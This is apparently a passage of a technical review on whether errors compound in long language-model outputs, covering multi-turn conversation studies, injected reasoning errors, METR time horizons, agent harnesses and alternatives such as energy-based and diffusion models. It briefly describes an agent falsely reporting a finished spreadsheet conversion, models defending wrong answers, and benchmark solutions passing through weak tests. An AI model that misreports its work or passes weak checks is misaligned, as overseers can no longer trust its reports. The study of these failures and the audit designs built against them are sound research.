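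The extra context greatly improved accuracy. On its hardest move with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. If it got the first move of a plan right, it usually got the following ones right too. In these short plans, the conditional error rate therefore fell after a correct first move, whereas in self-conditioning it rises after a mistake.

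With 12 pieces a side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate to 56%, from 16% with ordinary voting. With 13 a side, it solved the puzzle 76% of the time, while ordinary voting failed. LEAD used about 7 million tokens for the 195 moves, nearly five times as many as ordinary voting. The best amount of context therefore lies somewhere between none and all of it, and depends on the model. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make many moves per call than when it made one move per call without voting.

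### Longer chains with newer models

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a less tidy kind of chain. The models had to write programs that build machines in a simulated 3D world. Some of the machines have between 4 and 13 stages, and each stage must physically set off the next.

Models that used coding-agent software produced programs that ran nearly 100% of the time on most tasks. Programs written in a single reply ran less often, so the researchers had GPT-6 Astra repair the technical errors without changing the design. The share of programs that ran then rose substantially for many models, but scores for how well the machines were built and worked rose only modestly. Most of the remaining problems were therefore in the machines' design, where no error message identifies the mistake.

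The benchmark scores each stage and each transition, then averages the scores. A machine that breaks at its last stage can get the same average as one that breaks at its first, so these averages do not show whether the conditional error rate rises along the chain.

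## Recovery and breakdown in open-ended text and long tasks

A story, a conversation or a software project has many acceptable continuations, unlike a running sum. Success at such open-ended tasks often depends most on whether the model returns to acceptable output after a mistake.

### Continuing from scrambled text

In the late 2010s, many researchers believed that exposure bias made generated text steadily worse as it got longer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, tested this on a transformer trained on Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 20 words of an article, then 20 to 60 more words from either the real article or the model itself. Then they scored the next 20 words the model wrote.

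Continuations of real text scored at most about 1% better than continuations of the model's own text, and this advantage did not grow as the opening got longer. After the longest openings, human raters gave an average quality of 3.61 out of 5 to continuations of real text and 3.59 to continuations of the model's own text. Shuffling the words of the real openings lowered the scores by roughly 6 to 9%, but this drop shrank rather than grew as the model kept writing.

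This is good evidence that fluency recovers but weak evidence about whether the text is true, because the automatic scores mostly compared short runs of words with those in real articles. In one sample, the model wrote in good English that a British-decorated air officer flew large numbers of Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. Tianxing He and colleagues also point out that a model that ignored its context completely would easily pass their test. Their texts were also short. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-2's excess error grew with length, but they followed it for only up to 512 tokens.

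### Defending a false answer

A model can stay fluent while it builds on a mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities.

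Both models gave their answer in the first word over 95% of the time and then justified it. ChatGPT was right on 40% of questions and GPT-4 on 17%. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly said no. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised that 67% of its own false justifications were wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

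The models therefore had the knowledge to reject most of these false justifications, but wrote them anyway because they fitted the answer already in the context. Razied had described the same mechanism in chess commentary.

Asking the models to think step by step before they answered reduced the errors to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. This suggests that much of the damage came from committing to an answer too early. Step-by-step reasoning did not teach the models to correct their mistakes, however. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it could recognise as false. The researchers had also chosen questions that the models could not answer in one step, so these error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and both models are now more than three years old.

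### Wrong turns in conversation

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving a model the whole task at once. The study split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. The user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers early may say three hours and then have to revise this to five.

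"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on programming, database queries, maths and three other kinds of task, in more than 200,000 conversations. Performance fell by 39% on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

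On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried repeating what the user had said.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, the final message contains all the information needed for the task, yet performance is 16 to 20 points lower than in the first row. The earlier messages must be lowering performance. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, proposed full solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on those solutions.

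This is a failure to recover, but it doesn't look like compounding error. In a separate test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared when the researchers split an instruction into two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. If each turn added risk, eight pieces should have been much worse than two.

The models were also still able to do the tasks, as their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points, so whether a conversation succeeded depended heavily on chance.

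#### How much the model's own replies matter

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every earlier model reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than expected if the model's own text were the main cause of the loss.

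The effect was larger than average in some conversations. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, they could improve the result by replacing just one reply, although most of the replacements they tested made no difference.

Some of these improvements are probably luck. They tested about six replies per conversation, and each test gave the model another attempt at a task it had already done better when given the full instruction. Laban and colleagues had found that results varied a lot between runs even at a temperature of zero. The 64% is therefore an upper estimate of how often one bad reply was to blame in these conversations.

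Training can recover most of the lost performance, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) proposes a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher sees the whole task in one message, while the student sees the same information spread over a conversation and learns to respond as the teacher does. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. They still wrote one token at a time and had no stronger model to learn from, so autoregression cannot have been what kept their performance low.

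*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misreading what the user wants. It adds a second component that turns vague messages into explicit instructions before the model answers. It also argues that larger models alone will not fix the problem. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that strong models lost about as much as weak ones.

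### Drift that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user keeps pulling a model away from its instructions. The model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on for eight turns. At each turn, the researchers used KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as an example of a model that keeps to its goal.

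The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. It averaged about 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B version. It also stayed within a fairly narrow band in simulated customer-service conversations.

Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far. Their evidence is that the divergence tended to fall after a high value and rise after a low one, but random variation around a constant level would produce the same pattern. If the values at successive turns were independent, regressing each change on the current value would give a slope of −1. The slopes they found for the two Llama models without reminders were −1.05 and −1.43. There is therefore little sign that the divergence grew over these conversations, but the data don't show that anything pulls the model back.

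In the customer-service conversations, reminding the model of its goal lowered the divergence by 6 to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated long-run divergence for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes their effect as consistent.

Quality can also stabilize at a poor level, as the rating of 2.8 out of 5 shows. In the two-state recovery model, if recovery is rare compared with error, performance levels off with the language model off track most of the time. Eight turns are also too few to test what happens in tasks that take thousands of steps.

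### Wrong thoughts placed in a model's reasoning

Researchers can test how well a reasoning model repairs its own errors by inserting a bad passage into its reasoning and letting the model continue. Two such studies reached nearly opposite conclusions, even though they tested some of the same models.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began the model's reasoning with text it had not written. Some of these openings contained a solution to a different question, and others contained an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. They mainly tested open versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

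Performance fell with every kind of bad opening, by as much as 92%. The larger models could nearly always identify an irrelevant passage when asked about it separately, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. When the irrelevant opening was short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

The researchers examined 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant openings. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it re-examined its work, but only within that line of thought, without detecting that it was answering the wrong question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the bad opening helped most when the opening had reached a wrong answer. Even then, the models recovered to at most about half their normal performance.

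von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, were much more encouraging. They took correct reasoning that each of nine open models had written itself, cut it off at one of five points, and usually changed only the last step. The changes included a wrong calculation, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from each altered version. In most conditions, it reached the right answer in a majority of attempts on nearly every problem. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

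The difference in design probably explains most of the disagreement. In the first study, all of the model's reasoning so far was wrong or irrelevant. In the second, a single bad step usually followed correct work, and the researchers had kept only problems that every model could already solve. Models seem to recover well when most of their context is correct and relevant, and badly otherwise. A long task could therefore go well for a long time, then fail permanently once enough of the later work depends on a wrong assumption.

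Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could also make the reasoning more than three times as long. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, it became shorter but accuracy fell. They attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "let me check", which often come before a correction.

A model can reach the right answer without correcting an error in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that correct an inserted error from models that silently bypass it. When a model bypasses the error, its written reasoning does not determine the answer. Such cases may account for part of a high recovery rate on problems the model already finds easy.

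Finding an error and fixing it are also separate skills. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first mistake in finished reasoning on five kinds of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 64 to 92% of cases, depending on the puzzle, and GPT-4 in 17 to 62%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four small open models that are not specialised for reasoning. They solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. However, inserting a statement of low confidence from an outside monitor steered them away from wrong lines of reasoning, so it may help to leave error detection to a separate component.

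### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Running a business for months gives a model many chances to go wrong and to recover. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs had models operate a simulated vending machine over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee, and each decision was easy.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended at $476. Every model had runs that broke down. In some, the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and in others it fell into long loops of irrelevant messages and rarely got out.

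Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. This suggests that a full context window was not the main cause, although long contexts may still have done some harm. The loops look more like the behaviour Yang and colleagues produced with bad openings, in which the model keeps extending what it has already written.

Newer models manage the business much better. In results published in February 2026 for the successor test, Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the same $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. The average doesn't measure how often runs still break down, which could matter more for a real business.

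### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR tests AI models on software and research tasks. It measures their 50% horizons by the time a skilled person would need for a task, not in steps. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

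That is an increase of more than 270 times in about three years. It refutes any claim that error rates cannot fall fast enough for language models to take on much longer tasks. But it is unclear how far the trend applies outside the test. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat the trend as a measurement rather than a law in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. They note that researchers dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether human working time on a benchmark carries over to messier real work.

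#### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reading of METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an AI system working on a task has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time the task would take a person. If h is the 50% horizon, then

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding-error formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If it holds, GPT-4 had an 18% chance of failing per minute of human work, and Mythos Preview has at most about a 0.07% chance. Ord explained the pattern by supposing that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any subtask means failing the whole task.

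If the failure rate is constant, as the model assumes, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. We can check this against measured horizons. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about five hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

The table compares this prediction with METR's results for three 2025 models on its original set of tasks. The last two models have higher 50% horizons on the set METR introduced in January 2026.

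| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The half-life model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well and Claude Opus 4.5 badly. Given its 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, so its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. One curve through both of its horizons is 2^(−(t/h)^0.48). On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, this curve gives a 26% chance of success, whereas the half-life model gives 6%.

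One possible explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because the system has understood the problem by then or can repair its earlier mistakes. Ord noted that people's success rates in METR's data also fall more slowly than an exponential, and suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length, which flattens the curve just as differences between prompts can. METR's success curves compare different tasks, not stages of the same task, so we cannot use them to tell these explanations apart. The estimates are also rough, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

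Which horizon matters depends on how bad a failure would be. A user who can check the result and try again will get more out of a high 50% horizon than one who needs the first attempt to work. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, but that was not typical of the longer trend. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling roughly every four months.

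### What tools, tests and fresh contexts contribute

METR tests models that can run commands, read the results and change their approach, so its horizons do not measure unaided text generation. Software around the model, often called a harness, runs these tools, stores notes and decides what goes into each new context. Chen, Wang and Qu report that a better harness often lets the same model complete longer tasks, and they leave open how much of the success on long tasks comes from the model.

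Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, describe one such system in detail and compare it with a standard harness. It divides the work among three roles, all normally played by the same model:

1. A manager reads a record of what is done and what remains, and defines the next subtask. It has no access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out that subtask in a fresh context, without the history of earlier attempts.
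3. An auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the files, programs or screen and reports what actually changed. It may not alter the result.

Only the record and the audit reports are passed to the next round. If the executor reports that it has converted a spreadsheet but the file is empty, the record lists the conversion as unfinished. A later executor then starts from the correct state, without the reasoning that led to the false report. This avoids the conditions under which ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified their mistakes.

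| Test | Model | Standard harness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, tasks that combine several interfaces | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, office and desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a subset of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The model's parameters are the same in both columns, so the gains come from how the system uses the model. On WeaveBench, the new harness removed more than half of the failures. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that writing one token at a time made the failures unavoidable, since every role still writes that way. The 80.7% score measures the whole system, so the model would not necessarily do as well in a single unbroken text. Even the 51.8% score was achieved with tools.

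The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the fresh contexts from that of the audits. Each round also runs the model in three roles, and the extra computation may explain part of the gain. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system still failed more than 90% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

An auditor that uses the same model as the executor may overlook the same errors, just as voting fails when most attempts make the same mistake. Inspecting the real files reduces this risk, because whether a file is empty does not depend on what the model expects to find. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research in which models did not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

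Outside checks can be wrong too. The same survey cites studies of SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, which found that a substantial share of reported solutions passed because the tests were weak or the answers had leaked into the training data. A long project that relies on weak tests can pass them all while errors build up in the code.

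## Whether generating text in another way would remove the problem

LeCun's remedy is to stop generating text autoregressively, which would change three things at once. An autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, learns only from contexts that people wrote during next-token training, and commits to each token without searching through alternatives or going back. Any of these could cause errors in long text, and developers can change one without the others. For example, reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own output, but the model still generates one token at a time.

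### Next tokens that are hard to compute

By the chain rule, next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts, but a model may be unable to compute them. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a standard language model spends only polynomial time on each token, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Some next-token probabilities take longer than that to compute.

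Suppose a text gives a number followed by its prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". Checking this takes one multiplication. But to write the "89", a model must already have factored 8,633, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer. The same fact is easy to write in the other order, as "89 × 97 = 8,633", because each token then takes little computation.

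Lin and colleagues show that more training data and computation cannot remove this limit. The model's parameter count would have to grow faster than any power of the text's length.

Reasoning tokens help because a model does another round of computation for each one it writes, so the computation it can do per answer is limited only by how much room it has to write. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites several theoretical papers in which intermediate steps extend what a transformer can compute. To factor 8,633, a model could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and it would reach 89 on the 24th prime. This method wouldn't work for a number whose smallest prime factor has 100 digits, because the working would be far longer than any context window.

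The alternatives that Lin and colleagues consider also have drawbacks. One is a model that first samples some hidden variables and then generates the text. A reasoning model resembles this if we count only its final answer as the text. Calculating the probability of an answer then takes a lot of computation, because it is a sum over all the different workings that could have led to it. The other is an energy-based model, which scores whole texts but cannot be sampled efficiently. It could easily check whether given factors were right, but would still have to search for them.

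This is a real limit on next-token models, but it differs from the one in LeCun's formula. This limit implies that models will fail at particular tokens that need a lot of computation, even in a short text, and it gives no reason to expect a constant risk of error at every token.

### A first step that training fails to teach

The second possible cause is training on human-written contexts. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) say the compounding-error argument too readily assumes that this training produces an accurate next-token predictor. A model with a 1% error rate per token will rarely finish a long text without a mistake, but it is still right 99% of the time, so software that detected errors and backtracked could get a correct answer from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore looked for a task on which training would fail to produce an accurate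 model in the first place.

Their task uses a path-star graph, in which several paths lead out from one central node. The model sees all the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. For example, suppose the connections are

31→66, 4→17, 52→8, 66→23, 4→31, 17→52

and the model has to get from 4 to 23. The right answer is 4, 31, 66, 23. The only difficult choice is between 17 and 31 at the beginning. The easiest way to make it is to work backwards from the goal: 66 leads to 23, and 31 leads to 66.

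In next-token training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each token it predicts. Once it has seen "4, 31", it can find 66 by looking up the connection that starts at 31, and it can predict every later node the same way without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

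Once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first node. That prediction depends on several backward steps, and a mistake in any of them will probably make the answer wrong, so a partly correct method barely lowers the loss. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works.

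The experiments support this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two sizes of transformer and a Mamba model on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a tenth of the time with ten. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path correctly in nearly every case, even if it led away from the goal.

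The models here failed at the first choice and then followed the wrong path almost flawlessly. Errors did not accumulate, so a longer path would not by itself make the task harder to execute. The graphs also came from the training distribution, so distance from human text or any other training text cannot explain the failure.

Two changes to the training helped. In the first, researchers replaced the correct path in the model's input with uninformative placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the connections alone. This worked on some easier graphs, where the model learned the later nodes first, but in most cases the model could not fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the method as inconsistent. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) uses the same puzzle to test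 several other ways of training a model to predict more than one future token.

The second change was to have the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Even small models trained from scratch then learned the task, still using ordinary next-token training. The failure therefore comes from combining human-written contexts with an answer that leaves out the necessary working. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that chains of reasoning can make such tasks learnable, and note that their training data did not include the reversed path before the answer.

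*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* conjectures that ordinary writing has the same problem, but acknowledges that this is difficult to test. A novel may open with a conflict, reveal a backstory and use it to resolve the conflict. The novelist has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model trained on the finished novel can learn to write a plausible resolution from the backstory it has just read. The model might then introduce conflicts at random and force contrived endings on them. Published novels rarely include the author's outline, but reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing one if there is a way to judge the resulting story.

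They also claim that no outside software could recover a plan from a model that fails in this way. That seems too strong for their own task, because a program could check whether each path ends at the goal and, if it does not, have the model generate another. With two paths, this would take two attempts on average. Retrying becomes impractical when a text requires many such choices and the program can check only the finished result. Ten independent choices between two options would take 1,024 attempts on average.

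### Committing to one token at a time

The last possible cause is that the model must choose a token before exploring where that choice leads. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues make this criticism in *Thinking into the Future* and add that a model normally spends the same amount of computation on easy and difficult tokens. They propose a method called latent lookahead, which trains models to look beyond the next token.

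Developers can also add search without changing the model. A program can have the model write several possible next steps, evaluate them, continue from the best one, and return to another if that fails. The model still generates every step autoregressively, but the system can now undo early choices. LeCun might not count the whole system as a pure language model, but its success would show that the problem was being unable to undo those choices rather than generating text one token at a time.

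Search requires a good way to evaluate the options. Beam search ranks them by probability alone, and in the GPT-2 experiment by Arora and colleagues it produced more excess error than ordinary sampling. A proof checker is a much better guide because it tests for what the user wants, a valid proof, but developers may have nothing better than another model's rating to evaluate a novel.

### Scoring whole texts

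An energy-based model assigns a complete text a single number, called its energy, which is lower for better texts. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), a draft blog post, gives the Lean proof checker as a hand-built example. The checker accepts or rejects a whole proof, which is like giving valid proofs zero energy and invalid ones infinite energy. Because an energy-based model scores the text as a whole, it has no sequence of choices in which errors could compound.

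An energy-based model still has to find a good text. To turn energies into probabilities, we give each text a weight of e^(−energy) and divide by the total weight of all possible texts. For texts of 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, that total has about 10^470 terms. An autoregressive model sums over only 50,000 tokens at each step, or 5 million terms for the whole text. A system can avoid the larger sum by comparing the energies of a few candidate texts, but it needs a way to propose them, which could be an autoregressive model.

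Scoring can also fail on long outputs. If a learned scorer misses a certain share of false steps, it has more chances to miss one in a longer proof. The Lean checker avoids this because it applies exact rules, but no comparable rules exist for checking whether a biography is true.

In principle, the two kinds of model can represent the same distributions. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) establish an exact one-to-one correspondence between them in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. To see how whole-text scores become next-token probabilities, define the value of an unfinished text as

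V(text so far) = log of the total weight of all its possible completions

Then

q(next token | text so far) = e^(V(text so far + next token) − V(text so far))

Suppose an energy-based model gives positive weight to only three continuations of "White took the": 3 to "queen and won", 1 to "queen and lost" and 4 to "pawn and won". The first two have half of the total weight, so the equivalent autoregressive model writes "queen" with probability 1/2. After "queen and", it writes "won" with probability 3/4. It therefore writes "queen and won" with probability 3/8, the same as the energy-based model.

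The probability of "queen" already reflects every possible ending, so a next-token model can account for future text without generating it. Blondel and colleagues identify the correspondence as a special case of the soft Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it.

This refutes the claim that predicting one token at a time is inherently short-sighted, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will look ahead well. For every path-star graph, there is a next-token function that always chooses the right first node, but the models Bachmann and Nagarajan trained failed to learn it. The correspondence is also consistent with the limit Lin and colleagues proved, because a function may be quick to compute in one form and extremely slow in the other, much as multiplying numbers is quick but factoring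 their product can be extremely slow.

Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *NRGPT* (2026) makes a small change to the GPT design so that the model processes tokens by moving them across an energy landscape. The model performed well on Shakespeare's text and a simple nested-list task, among others. *NRGPT* proves that under some conditions this process follows the slope of the landscape downhill, but notes that those conditions don't necessarily give the best models.

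In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train language models on text the models have generated, adjusting each model until certain statistics of its output match those of human-written completions. They report that this is as accurate as reinforcement learning with automatic checks, without needing a checker, and that it improves perplexity. The method changes what the model learns from, so its success would be evidence against training only on human-written contexts, not against next-token generation.

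Miranda suggests that the fairest test would compare energy-based and autoregressive models of the same size, trained with the same data and computation, but reports no such results. Miranda also argues that comparing autoregressive models with and without a checker would be more informative about compounding errors.

### Filling in many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and reveals some at each step until the text is complete. It can fill in the tokens in any order. In the path-star example, it could write 66 just before the goal, then 31, so it wouldn't have to guess at the beginning. *Beyond Autoregression* proposes diffusion for reasoning and planning, and argues that left-to-right training on general text probably also makes some tokens much harder to learn than others.

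Diffusion may also be faster, because each step can fill in many tokens. But the model usually chooses the tokens within a step independently, even when they have to agree. Suppose a sentence may use either "she" and "her" or "he" and "his", with equal probability. If the model fills in both words at once, each word is plausible by itself, but half the time they don't match.

We can calculate what this does to a long text. Assume that the model is otherwise perfect, that the text contains m pairs of words that must match, and that each word is equally likely to appear in any of S steps. The two words of a pair appear in the same step with probability 1/S and then disagree half the time, so

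P(every pair matches) = (1 − 1/(2S))^m

This is the compounding-error formula with an error rate of 1/(2S) per pair, where S is the number of steps. To have a 50% chance that every pair matches, a text with 100 pairs needs about 72 steps and a text with 1,000 pairs needs about 720. With 72 steps, fewer than 1% of pairs fail to match on average at either length, so a measure that averages over tokens would hardly show the difference between 72 and 720 steps.

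In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (2025), Feng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the diffusion models they study can reach nearly the best possible perplexity in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the text's length. But if the whole sequence must be correct, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to its length in the worst case. Diffusion then loses its speed advantage on the tasks for which LeCun's argument is most relevant, such as a proof in which every step matters.

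The theorem does not show that diffusion models with enough steps make more mistakes than autoregressive ones. They might plan better, because they can fill in the difficult parts in a convenient order. But giving up left-to-right generation does not by itself make the chance of a flawless text independent of its length.

### Planning with a world model

LeCun's own proposal goes further than any of these. He wants a system to plan with a learned world model before it acts:

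1. The system estimates the current state of the world, including relevant facts it cannot observe directly.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the result.
3. A cost function measures how far the predicted result is from the goal and whether it breaks any safety rules.
4. The system changes the imagined actions until it finds a sequence with a low cost, and then begins to act.

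In chess commentary, the state would include the position on the board, and the system would select what to report before choosing the words. On a path-star graph, the system could simulate both paths and check which one ends at the goal. In both cases it would search before committing to an answer, although an autoregressive model could still turn the finished plan into text.

But a world model's predictions can go wrong in the same way as generated text. If the model predicts one step at a time, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Under the same assumptions about errors, LeCun's compounding-error formula applies to video frames or positions of a robot arm just as it does to tokens. So if the formula means that every autoregressive language model is doomed, then every world model that works this way is doomed too.

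The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges for world models, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes them among the open problems. Search may make some errors more likely to matter, because it favours plans whose results the world model overrates.

### Recursive and non-recursive predictions

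*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares world models that feed their predictions back in as input with ones that don't. The models are language models trained to predict what a simulated environment would show after a given series of actions. The environments include ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments in text, and CEO-Bench, which simulates running a company.

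A recursive model predicted one step at a time and used each prediction as the input to the next. A direct model received all the actions at once and predicted only the final result. Some models worked from the full history, while others first condensed it into a written summary of the current state. The main new method used such a summary and listed in a single output the changes each action would cause. A program then applied the changes and left everything else unchanged.

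The table gives accuracy scores out of 100 for predictions one and ten steps ahead.

| Type of model | ScienceWorld, 1 step | 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, recursive | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Full history, direct | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| Summary, recursive | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 |
| Summary, list of changes | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |

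The recursive models lost more accuracy than their non-recursive counterparts. But the direct model that used the full history also lost 14 to 17 points, even though it never took its own predictions as input, so part of the decline must come from the difficulty of predicting further ahead. In a third environment, a set of text adventure games, the recursive model that used the full history was the best at predicting the wording of the next observation but the worst at twenty steps.

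The four models in the table differ in training as well as design. In a comparison on CEO-Bench with matched training, the non-recursive method scored 2.3 points higher on average than the recursive one after learning from a teacher's examples, and 3.1 points higher after reinforcement learning. This suggests that feeding predictions back does cause harm, but less than one might infer from the table alone.

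#### A false fact in the starting state

Wang and colleagues then tested how a single error spreads. They inserted a false claim that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week into the summary of its state and measured how many points the predictions lost.

| Points lost because of the false fact | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Average over 1 to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
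| Non-recursive, trained on a teacher's examples | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Non-recursive, fully trained | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

A false fact about something other than the scored quantities had almost no effect on any of the models, so they were not reacting to every disturbance.

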